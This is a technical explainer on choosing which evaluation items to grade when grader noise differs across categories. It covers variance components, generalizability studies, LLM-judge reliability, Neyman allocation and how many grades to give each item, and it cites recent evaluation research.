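# Choosing which evaluation items to grade when grades are noisy and some categories are noisier than others

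## Where the noise in an evaluation grade comes from

To evaluate an AI system, people give it prompts or tasks and grade its responses. Each prompt or task, together with the system's response to it, is an item. The grader may be a physician, a script that compares an answer with a key, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade responses. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts the price of a human judgement at 5 dollars and an LLM judge's at a cent or less, so grading 10,000 responses once by hand costs 50,000 dollars. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide which items to grade, which to grade again, and which grader to use. The choice can also be adaptive, with a selection rule that uses the grades seen so far to pick the next item.

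Choosing which items to grade is harder because some grades are less repeatable than others. A clear example comes from HealthBench, a data set for evaluating language models' medical answers, in which physicians mark whether a response meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. Physicians judging the same response against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They disagreed in only 1.9% of cases where nearly everyone passed the answer, but in 38.5% of cases where the average pass rate was below one half. Part of that gap is arithmetic, since a unanimous case leaves no room for disagreement, but a weaker version of the pattern remained after Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for this.

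Noise is heteroskedastic when its variance differs between items or categories. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much LLM judges vary between repeated calls on AILuminate, a safety benchmark with twelve hazard categories. The variance ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. Topic labels do not always predict noise this well. In HealthBench, all seven themes had disagreement rates between 19% and 30%, and no two medical specialties differed significantly.

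### Score, bias and noise

A simple model splits a grade into three parts:

$$y = s_i + b_j + \varepsilon$$

The item score s_i is the average grade that item i would get over infinitely many grades from the intended pool of graders. Grader bias, b_j, is the part of grader j's error that stays the same when j grades the item again. The last term, ε, averages to zero, and its variance depends on the item's category. The between-item variance, τ², is the variance of item scores within a category.

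Whether bias counts as noise depends on how the evaluator assigns graders. If a random member of the pool gives each grade, the biases vary from grade to grade and cancel over the pool. Their variation is then part of σ², the variance of single grades around the item score. If one LLM judge grades everything, its bias stays the same, and regrading with that judge can't reveal it. Saha and colleagues leave bias out and model a grade as a score plus zero-mean noise whose variance depends on the item. For illustration, they imagine a variance of about 0.0001 for answers to "What is 2+2?" and about 10 for answers to a question about effective leadership.

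With pass/fail grades, coded 1 and 0, the item score is the probability that a grader from the pool passes the response. The variance of a single grade around it is s(1 − s), which peaks at 0.25 when s is one half and falls to about 0.01 when s is 0.99. Borderline items are therefore noisy by construction. A category's σ² is the average of s(1 − s) over its items, and the category's pass rate p fixes the sum of the two variances:

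$$p(1-p) = \tau^2 + \sigma^2$$

The pass rate does not determine how the sum divides. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's publication AI 800-3, describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the word problems, the models were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, while the questions differed a lot from one another. On the logic task, the reverse was true. The variation between attempts came from the models rather than from graders, but in either case an evaluator cannot infer a category's noise from its average score.

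### The layers of randomness

The choice of items adds noise before any grading begins. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise treats questions as draws from a larger, unseen population. An evaluator who cares only about the suite at hand can ignore this source of noise once every item has an accurate score, but it can be the largest source for claims about the wider population. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, Messing attributes 72.2% of the variance of the average score to differences among items within the same category.

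The next source of noise is the system's own sampling, because most systems give different responses to the same prompt on different runs. An item includes its response, so a rerun creates a new item. This noise matters when the evaluator wants to know about the prompt, not just one response. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt a probability that a fresh response will show some behaviour, such as a refusal. They add that if the judge is random too, this probability describes the whole pipeline, not just the system. An average can hide much of this variation. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a scientific simulator, reports that a standard deviation of 5.5 points in the total score can go with 59% of the benchmark items flipping between reruns.

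LLM judges also sample their outputs, so repeated calls can produce different scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 55.3% of the variance in scores from repeated calls lay between questions and 44.7% was noise within a question. This noise is easy to miss. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked each judge for three independent grades per response and at first measured no noise, because the service that relayed the requests returned a stored copy of the first reply in 99.8% of cases. Setting a judge's sampling temperature to zero can also mislead because, as Messing points out, always choosing the most probable next word hides the judge's uncertainty without removing it.

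The amount of noise that comes from sampling the judge, relative to sampling the system, depends on the set-up. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three responses to each prompt, graded each response three times, and found that variance between responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between gradings. But that benchmark takes the majority verdict of three judges, which reduces the variance between gradings, so with a single judge that variance would probably be larger relative to the variance between responses.

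Graders also disagree with each other, often by much more than any one grader varies. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times on the same samples and got standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. Between three different judges, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221. For human graders, the best vocabulary comes from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, which Borgohain and Mariathas apply to HealthBench. Level noise is a grader's general leniency or severity, and it made up only 2.4% of the variance in the physicians' marks. Pattern noise is a grader's own reaction to a particular case, and occasion noise is what changes when the same grader sees the same case on another day. Together they account for most of an 81.8% remainder, which can't be broken down further because no physician graded the same case twice.

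Grading the same item repeatedly does not remove a judge's fixed bias. In *MÖVE*, one judge gave an average of 0.898 for faithfulness and another gave 0.823, and the gap persisted across samples. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), language models from several providers scored the same texts. Differences between the texts explained 34.4% of the variance, and steady differences between providers explained another 33.4%. The remaining 32.2% combined random noise with differences in how each model scored particular texts. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance of the benchmark score to steady judge offsets on the chat benchmark MT-Bench under its default settings. The two papers' percentages are not comparable, because the first decomposes the variance of single scores and the second decomposes the variance of an average in which the item-level noise has mostly cancelled.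 Both suggest that for an evaluator who uses one LLM judge, the choice of judge matters more than random variation between calls.

### Two senses of "irreducible"

Writers on machine learning divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Applied to grades, aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the next grade that would remain for someone who knew the item score exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the item score itself, and further grades reduce it. When a random member of the pool gives the next grade, the two add up:

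$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{next grade} \mid \text{grades so far}) = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s_i \mid \text{grades so far})$$

In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) derives a finer version that splits σ² into each annotator's own inconsistency and the disagreement between annotators. In one experiment, Lail gave an LLM judge written descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice, then updated the judge's predictions with up to ten rolls of each die. As the rolls came in, epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.190 to 0.052 on an entropy scale, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

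People call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, which is true of the noise in a single grade but not of the error of an average. To someone who knows the item score, the hundredth physician's grade is as unpredictable as the first. But the sum of n independent grades, each with variance σ², has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. If σ = 0.4, the average of 16 grades typically misses the item score by 0.4/√16 = 0.1, while the seventeenth grade will still typically miss it by 0.4.

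Confusing the two claims can lead evaluators to regrade too little or too much. An evaluator who has heard that disagreement among physicians is irreducible may decide that regrading a contested answer is useless, even when the answer has only a few grades and more would improve the estimate of its score. Another may keep regrading contested answers because their next grade is so hard to predict. If 50 out of 100 physicians passed an answer, the next verdict is as unpredictable as a coin flip, but the estimate of the item score has a standard error of just 0.05, so more grades would improve it little.

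The σ²/n rule also assumes that the grades' errors are independent. If all n grades share a bias b, the expected squared error of their average is b² + σ²/n, and adding grades reduces only the second term.

Even σ² is constant only for a given pool of graders, a given item and a given set of instructions. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that the two kinds of uncertainty are not absolute notions and that a change of context can turn one into the other. *Position* (2025) describes schools of thought that classify the same error differently. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) notes that variation among annotators is usually treated as irreducible, but if the guidelines cause some of it, better guidelines can reduce it. HealthBench offers evidence for this. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context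 or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where a separate panel saw no uncertainty and 13.4% where the panel saw only genuine medical ambiguity. Rewriting prompts might therefore remove some of the noise that regrading can only average out, though probably not much of it, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that the source of new data also matters. In Young's construction, a hidden coin flip determines the labels in one region but doesn't affect those in the region that supplies the training data. No amount of training data reveals the result of the flip, but a single label from the other region does. The bias of a lone LLM judge is similar, because the judge's repeat grades provide no information about that bias, while a grade from a trusted outside grader does.

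### An example with two categories

Suppose an evaluator has a large suite of pass/fail items and a budget of 1,000 grades. Half the items are clear, like factual questions with a known answer, and the other half are contested, like borderline medical advice. A grader picked at random from the same pool gives each grade, all grades cost the same, and the graders share no bias.

| Category | Share of suite | τ | σ | Variance of one grade (τ² + σ²) | Fail rate |
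|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | one half | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 | about 11% |
| Contested | one half | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 | about 50% |

The fail rates follow from the rule that p(1 − p) equals τ² + σ². Each row fits a simple pattern of item scores. In the clear category, nine items in ten have a score of 0.99 and the tenth has a score of 0.01, so graders almost always agree about which answers are bad. In the contested category, half of the items have a score of 0.8 and half have a score of 0.2. These answers also differ in quality, but one grader in five misjudges each one.

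Item scores are equally spread out in the two categories, and only the noise differs. Noise makes up 10% of the variance of a single grade on clear items and 64% on contested ones. The 44.7% reported in *The Coin Flip Judge?* falls between the two. The noise variance is 16 times as large on contested items as on clear ones, a smaller gap than the 33-fold range Messing found across hazard categories when counting only the noise from repeated judge calls.

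How the evaluator should use the 1,000 grades depends on the target, meaning what the evaluation is supposed to produce. The target may be an average, such as the pass rate of the whole suite, an accurate score for each item, or a model that predicts the grades of ungraded items from the graded ones. Some evaluators want to rank several systems, and a safety team may want to find as many failures as it can. Researchers who start from similar grades also choose different targets. Saha and colleagues try to keep the largest error on any single item small, while Kher and colleagues mostly want to know how many prompts have a pass probability above some threshold. The right share of the grades for the contested category changes with the target, even though the numbers for the clear and contested categories stay the same.

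## Measuring how noisy each category is

The two-category example started from known values of τ and σ. In practice an evaluator has to estimate them with a pilot, which is a first, evenly spread round of grading:

1. Draw items at random from each category, say 50 from each.
2. Collect at least two grades per item, each from a freshly drawn member of the grader pool, and record who gave them.
3. Compute the variance of the grades within each item, then average these variances over the category. This estimates σ².
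4. Average each item's r grades, compute the variance of those averages across the category, and subtract σ²/r. This estimates τ².

$$\hat\tau^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\text{item averages}) - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{r}$$

The subtraction is needed because an average of r grades still has an error with variance σ²/r, which spreads the averages further apart than the item scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, makes the same correction when estimating how widely models differ in ability. Without the correction, that estimate is too high by the average squared standard error.

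Suppose the pilot grades 50 contested items twice and the two graders disagree on 16 of them. A pair of pass/fail grades has variance 0 if the graders agree and 0.5 if they don't, so σ² is 16 × 0.5/50 = 0.16. If 17 of the other 34 items got two passes and 17 got two fails, the item averages have a variance of about 0.17. Then τ² = 0.17 − 0.16/2 = 0.09. Without the subtraction, the estimate of τ² would be 0.17, nearly twice as large.

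Running the same pilot in both categories takes 200 of the 1,000 grades, though these grades still count towards the evaluation itself.

### How rough the estimates are

If the noise is normally distributed, the relative standard error of the σ² estimate is √(2/df), where df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of items times r − 1. Fifty items graded twice give 50 degrees of freedom and a relative standard error of 20%, so the true σ² could easily be 0.13 or 0.19. Halving that error would take 200 items graded twice, which is 400 grades on one category. The estimate of τ² is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.04 on a value of 0.09, because it combines the errors of both variances.

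Pass/fail grades are not normally distributed, but the rule still works for contested items, where counting disagreements gives a relative standard error of 21%. It breaks down for clear items because graders disagree on only 2% of them. A pilot of 50 pairs will turn up one disagreement on average, and 37% of the time it will turn up none. The estimated σ² is then zero, even though the result is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 6%, or a σ² of 0.03. The pilot is enough to show that clear items are much less noisy than contested ones, but not whether the ratio of their σ² values is 8 or 30.

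Published figures for single categories need the same caution. The 33-fold range that Messing found across hazard categories comes from 36 prompts in twelve categories, an average of three per category. Four systems answered each prompt and the judges graded the answers many times, but one unusual prompt could still change a category's figure a lot.

In a small pilot, the subtraction can make the estimate of τ² negative. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring. This biases the estimate upward on average because it raises the negative estimates and leaves the others unchanged. Anand sets negative values to zero when reporting shares of variance but keeps them when computing the error of a design. Messing uses restricted maximum likelihood, an iterative fitting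 method that avoids negative estimates.

### Pooling by category

A few grades of one item are not enough to estimate that item's noise reliably. For example, three grades of a contested answer with a score of 0.2 will be identical with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, in which case the answer looks noiseless. An evaluator who collected more grades only for the items with the highest measured variance would therefore miss about half of the contested items by chance. Some algorithms correct for these underestimates. In a pilot, it is simpler to average the within-item variances over the whole category, so that items whose graders happened to agree balance items whose graders happened to disagree.

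Pooling treats every item in a category as equally noisy. This is right in the example, because a contested answer with a score of 0.8 and one with a score of 0.2 both have a noise variance of 0.16. When items in a category differ in noise, the pooled σ² is still the right average for the category, but it is too high for some items and too low for others. A useful category is therefore one that predicts disagreement and that the evaluator can assign before grading. In HealthBench, pooling by theme would produce seven similar values of σ², while pooling by whether the prompt lacks context would better separate noisy items from quiet ones.

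### Separating judges from random variation

A single σ² per category is enough if a random member of the pool gives each grade. An evaluator who uses LLM judges also decides how many judges to use and how often to call each one, which requires splitting σ² into its sources. The standard tool is generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. It divides measurement error, which classical test theory puts into one term, among raters, test items, occasions and any other factors that vary in the design (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025).

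The data come from a crossed design, in which every judge grades every item, preferably more than once. The k-th grade that judge j gives to item i is

$$y_{ijk} = s_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Each term has its own variance, called a variance component:

- The variance of s_i is τ².
- The variance of b_j, written σ_b², is level noise (leniency).
- The variance of c_ij, written σ_c², is pattern noise (reactions to particular items).
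- The variance of e_ijk, written σ_e², is occasion noise (for an LLM judge, variation between repeated calls).

If a randomly drawn judge gives each grade, σ² is the sum of σ_b², σ_c² and σ_e².

The evaluator estimates the variances by subtraction, as in the simple pilot, starting with the repeated calls. The variance among one judge's repeated grades of one item gives σ_e². The evaluator then averages those repeats and subtracts each item's and each judge's overall average. The variance of what is left, minus σ_e² divided by the number of repeats, gives σ_c². Finally, the variance of the judges' averages gives σ_b² and the variance of the items' averages gives τ², each after subtracting the noise that remains in those averages.

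With only one grade per judge and item, as in HealthBench, we can estimate only the sum of σ_c² and σ_e². More data of the same kind doesn't help separate them. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* had 14,400 scores, one for each combination of 300 writers, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring models, and still could not separate the highest-order interaction from random error. Lail makes the same point about human annotators and adds that anyone who needs only the sum doesn't have to separate the two.

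When people do the grading, recording who gave each grade matters as much as collecting repeat grades. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators usually collect three to five annotations per item and often omit persistent rater identifiers. The paper uses a data set in which 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and simulates comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other. With 5,000 grades and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when raters were redrawn separately for every item, which treats each grade as if it came from a new person. It rose to 0.045 when the same raters were kept across items, as happens in practice, so the first method made the evidence look stronger than it was.

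### Predicting the precision of a planned design

Estimating the components is called a G-study (generalizability study). The D-study (decision study) that follows uses them to predict the error of designs that nobody has run yet. Each component enters divided by the number of independent draws the design averages over. For the average score of one system on n items, with J judges each grading every item r times, the predicted variance is

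$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{nJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nJr}$$

The first term applies when the items stand in for a wider population. To see the formula at work, suppose that LLM judges grade the contested category and that its σ² of 0.16 splits into 0.01 for leniency, 0.09 for reactions to particular items and 0.06 for variation between calls. Here are three ways to spend 400 grades:

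| Design | Standard error of the category average | Standard error of one item's score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 items, one judge, one call each | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| 100 items, one judge, four calls each | 0.109 | 0.34 |
| 100 items, four judges, one call each | 0.061 | 0.20 |

Leniency is the smallest of the components, but it accounts for nearly all the error of the average in both one-judge designs because only adding judges reduces it. For a single item's score, three extra calls to the same judge reduce the error a little, while three extra judges halve it.

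Messing's analysis of AILuminate shows a similar pattern with real judges. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and differences in how they reacted to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average. The D-study predicted that using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one wording.

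### More judges or more prompts

Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* (September 2026) applies this method to comparisons between systems. In the study, 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt configurations) answered the same prompts from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A slightly different line-up of systems answered a fourth set of prompts, which Anand had selected because systems' answers to them differed in quality. Nine LLM judges graded the answers from 0 to 5, three times each, and the whole data set holds 373,019 calls.

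When two systems face the same prompts and the same judges, a hard prompt or a harsh judge affects both and drops out of the difference. The remaining error comes from interactions with the system, such as a judge's taste for one system's style. With n_p prompts, n_j judges and n_r repeats, the error variance of a system's score is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{spj}^2}{n_p n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_p n_j n_r}$$

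where the subscripts s, p and j stand for system, prompt and judge. The second term does not contain n_p, so a judge's taste for particular systems remains however many prompts the evaluator adds.

Anand expresses the result as a generalizability coefficient, σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_δ²), where σ_s² is the real variance between systems. A common threshold for adequate reliability is 0.8. With one judge, adding prompts can raise the coefficient only towards a limit of σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²). On MT-Bench with its own grading instructions, two judges and 30 prompts reached 0.75, as did one judge and 77 prompts. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of prompts. Anand also searched for the best way to allocate a fixed number of calls under a generic rubric. On MT-Bench, the best design used 30 prompts and four judges for 120 calls, and 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080 calls. Whatever the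 total number of calls, the best design called each judge only once per answer. Repeated calls are necessary to measure σ_e², but they were a poor way to reduce the error of these comparisons.

The algebra implies that a single judge has a ceiling, but how low it is depends on which judges the evaluator would consider using. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of a model already on the panel, accessed through a different provider. With all nine judges and the generic rubric, the ceiling was below 0.8 on all four sets, and only 0.60 on MT-Bench. With the six current models, it was above 0.8 on three of the four sets and 0.798 on MT-Bench. Those six models came from only two companies.

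The grading format mattered even more. The ceiling rose to 0.986 when four judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, though this part of the study covered only 11 systems. The format also introduced a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The advice to add judges before adding prompts therefore holds for rubric scoring, and a pilot should use the format planned for the evaluation.

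The coefficient also depends on how different the systems are, because it includes σ_s². Anand prefers the minimum detectable difference, 1.96√(2σ_δ²), which leaves σ_s² out. With 30 MT-Bench prompts, one judge and one call per answer, this difference was 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were smaller than that.

### What repeat calls to one judge cannot reveal

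A pilot that calls one judge several times per item measures only the σ_e² part of the judge's noise. It can't detect the judge's leniency, and the judge's reactions to particular items look like real differences between items because they don't change from call to call. With the component values assumed for the table above, such a pilot would estimate σ² as 0.06 instead of 0.16 and τ² as 0.18 instead of 0.09. The evaluator would conclude that contested items have little grading noise and differ greatly from one another.

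*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a second run of the judge reproduced every score in a 20-response pilot, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000. A judge that made the same mistakes every time would get the same coefficient. Zhu then had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists, with answers built so that the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge credited 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, needs no second run and no correct labels. But it was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it did not reveal the judge's leniency.

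Learning about the judge itself takes either trusted labels or a design that varies the judge, and such a design needs more than a few variants. Zhu simulated a study in which a judge graded 210 responses under three wordings of its instructions. The estimated variance between wordings was right on average, at 0.177, but its standard deviation across simulated studies was 0.183. This matches the rule for the pilot, which predicts a relative error of √(2/2), or 100%, because three wordings leave two degrees of freedom. Three judges also leave two degrees of freedom, however many items they grade, so Messing's 43.8% describes those three judges fairly but is only a rough guide to others. Even a well-measured panel can be wrong. On a summarisation data set, Anand raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959 by adding judges and items, but rank agreement with three human experts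 rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes the problem worse. A judge that would pass a borderline answer in 60% of calls at temperature one may pass it every time at temperature zero. Averaging over calls could have reduced the random variation, but once it becomes a fixed reaction to that item, only other judges or wordings can reduce it. Messing notes that when a judge reasons at length before grading, an early choice of words can lock in a verdict that doesn't reflect the range of verdicts the model would otherwise give.

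Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove the variation either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, doing so cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between calls from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Newer models also differ in how much their scores vary at temperature zero. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models regrade 15 Thai bar-exam answers at that setting with three random seeds. Claude 4.6 Opus gave essentially the same scores each time. The average standard deviation was 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

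Raising the judge's temperature can greatly increase σ_e² with little change in how well its average scores rank the responses. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation per response rose with temperature from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01, while the rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the true levels stayed near 0.88. A σ² measured at one temperature therefore can't be used for another, so the pilot has to run at the temperature the evaluation will use.

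## Estimating an average: more items or repeat grades

With estimates of τ² and σ² from a pilot, an evaluator can plan the remaining grades. To estimate an average, the evaluator has to decide how many grades each category gets and whether they go to new items or to items that already have one.

### Dividing grades between categories

Start with the case in which every grade goes to a new item, drawn at random from its category. A single grade then has variance τ² + σ², so its total standard deviation in category h is

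$$S_h = \sqrt{\tau_h^2 + \sigma_h^2}$$

If category h makes up a share w_h of the suite and gets n_h grades, the variance of the estimated suite average is

$$\sum_h \frac{w_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

One more grade in category h lowers this sum by w_h²S_h²/[n_h(n_h + 1)]. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that always giving the next grade to the category with the largest reduction produces the best allocation at every budget. If a grade in category h costs c_h, the evaluator compares reductions per dollar instead. These even out when w_h²S_h²/(c_h n_h²) is the same in every category, which gives

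$$n_h \propto \frac{w_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper on stratified sampling.

In the running example, the total standard deviation is 0.32 for clear items and 0.5 for contested ones. The two categories have equal weight and all grades cost the same, so the contested category gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.32), or 61%, of the 1,000 grades. This allocation gives the suite's pass rate a standard error of 1.29 percentage points, compared with 1.32 for an even split. The variance is about 5% lower, the same reduction as adding 50 grades to the even split. If contested grades cost four times as much because they need a specialist, the contested category gets 44% of the grades and 76% of the money.

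Dividing the grades in proportion to grading noise (σ) alone would make the variance 16% higher than an even split would. Since σ is 0.1 for clear items and 0.4 for contested ones, the contested category would get 80% of the grades, leaving 200 clear items. That is too few to average out the differences in quality among them.

When some categories get more than their share of the grades, the evaluator has to average each category separately and then weight each average by the category's share of the suite. The true pass rate in the example is 69.6%, but pooling all 1,000 grades would give about 65.2%, because contested items are over-represented. That error is more than three times the standard error.

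### Why the gain is usually small

For two categories of equal size, the gain over an even split depends only on the ratio of their total standard deviations:

| Ratio of total standard deviations | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|
| 1.6 (running example) | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 40% |

The reduction in variance cannot exceed 50%, since moving every grade from one category to the other only doubles the number of grades in the second. Small departures from the best split raise the variance very little, because the variance curve is flat near its minimum.

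Pass/fail grades limit the gain further. A category with pass rate p has a total standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and still 0.3 when p is 10% or 90%. If every category's pass rate is between 10% and 90%, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by at most 6.25% compared with grading each category in proportion to its size, however many categories there are. Larger gains require a category whose items nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

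Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, work out when an evaluator who has to estimate the variances still does better than an even split. They minimise the summed squared errors of the category averages, which gives the same shares as minimising the error of the suite average when categories are equally large. The available gain is proportional to K² times the variance of the standard deviations across the K categories, so it disappears when the standard deviations are equal. They weigh this gain against the error from estimating the shares in a pilot, and give an exact condition for normally distributed grades. With the running example's numbers, the condition requires at least 16 pilot grades per category, so a modest pilot is enough to beat an even split, though only by a few per cent.

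### Learning the variances while grading

An adaptive evaluator starts with a pilot, computes the shares, and updates them as more grades come in. The main danger is that, by chance, the pilot makes a category look less noisy than it is. Suppose the pilot grades ten clear items once each. There is a 32% chance that all ten pass, even though 11% of clear items fail on average. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a rule that relies on this estimate alone gives the clear category no more grades, so the estimate stays at zero. The evaluator reports a 100% pass rate for clear items, which makes the suite average 5.4 percentage points too high, about four times the standard error of the planned design. With 50 clear items in the pilot, the chance of seeing no failures drops below 1%.

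Morikawa and colleagues measured this damage by simulating pools of 100,000 units in five categories, with a model's error rate rising from 2% in the largest category to 35% in the smallest, and budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels. A rule that set its shares once from a very small pilot had 4 to 38 times the mean squared error of the ideal allocation. A greedy rule that kept updating its estimates had 5 to 79 times the ideal error. Giving every category the same number of labels produced an error only 36% to 49% above the ideal. By the variance formula above, allocating labels in proportion to category size would have produced an error about 14% above it.

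The same happened with real data. Morikawa and colleagues trained a classifier on online comments and divided the test comments into five equal groups by the classifier's confidence. Its error rate was 31.2% in the least confident group and 2.1% in the most confident. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the least confident group, but the greedy rule gave it 1,506, and its mean squared error was 34 times that of the ideal allocation. This ratio grows with the budget because the ideal allocation keeps getting more accurate, while the greedy rule's estimate for the group it neglects doesn't improve. An even split was between 1% and 21% worse than the ideal, depending on the budget.

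These failures mostly come from tiny pilots. In another test by Morikawa and colleagues, with continuous outcomes, the greedy rule's error was 1.7 to 3 times the ideal after a pilot of two observations per category, but within 2% of the ideal after five. Pass/fail categories with few failures need more than five observations, as the ten clear items show.

One way to prevent starvation is to allocate grades according to an upper bound on each category's standard deviation, as Carpentier and Munos do in *Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo*. A category with few grades has a loose bound, so it keeps getting grades until there is enough evidence that its standard deviation is low. They prove that the excess error over the ideal allocation shrinks roughly as n^(−3/2), where n is the number of samples. The ideal error shrinks as 1/n, so the relative excess falls by a factor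 of about three when the budget grows tenfold. That result depends on how much the categories' standard deviations differ. Carpentier, Munos and Antos (2015), in *Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling*, also give a slower rate, n^(−7/6), that doesn't depend on these differences.

Morikawa and colleagues' TS-Neyman rule uses randomness instead. Before each grade, it draws a plausible variance for each category from a probability distribution that narrows as grades accumulate, then picks the category where another grade would help most if those draws were correct. The rule will sometimes draw a high variance for a category with few grades and so pick it again. It stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the simulated pass/fail test and about 8% on the online comments.

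A simpler safeguard for pass/fail grades is to add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each category's counts when setting the shares, and to leave them out of the reported average. Ten passes out of ten then give a standard deviation of 0.28, close to the true 0.32. Morikawa and colleagues also advise setting a minimum number of grades per category, because a category that is small or whose grades vary little can matter for safety even if it adds little to the error of the average.

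When the likely gain is 5%, as in the running example, an even split is reasonable. An adaptive rule is worth the trouble when the standard deviations estimated from the pilot differ by a factor of three or more.

### How many grades per item

So far every grade has gone to a new item. This is always best for estimating an average if adding an item requires nothing beyond grading it. The variance of a category's average is (τ² + σ²)/n with n grades on n items, and (2τ² + σ²)/n with two grades on each of n/2 items. The noise averages out equally well in both designs, but the second covers half as many items.

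Repeat grades become worthwhile when items are expensive. An agent may have to run for hours before there is anything to grade, or an expert may have to write each task. Let a be the cost of a new item before grading and g the cost of a grade. With a budget B and r grades per item, the evaluator can afford B/(a + gr) items, so the variance of the category's average is

$$\frac{(a + gr)(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/r)}{B}$$

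Multiplying out the numerator leaves two terms that depend on r. The term τ²gr rises with r because repeat grades use up money that could have bought new items, and σ²a/r falls because repeats average out noise. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 a}{\tau^2 g}}$$

For contested items, σ²/τ² is 0.16/0.09, so r* is 1.3 when a new item costs the same as a grade and 4 when it costs nine times as much. For clear items, r* is 0.33 and 1 at those same relative costs, so one grade per item is enough. The budget B does not appear in the formula, so extra money should go to more items, with the same number of grades each.

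The evaluator has to round r* to a whole number. This table shows how much the variance for contested items exceeds that of the best whole number:

| Cost of a new item | 1 grade | 2 grades | 4 grades | 8 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | best | +36% | +108% | +252% |
| Same as a grade | best | +2% | +30% | +98% |
| Nine times a grade | +48% | +11% | best | +11% |

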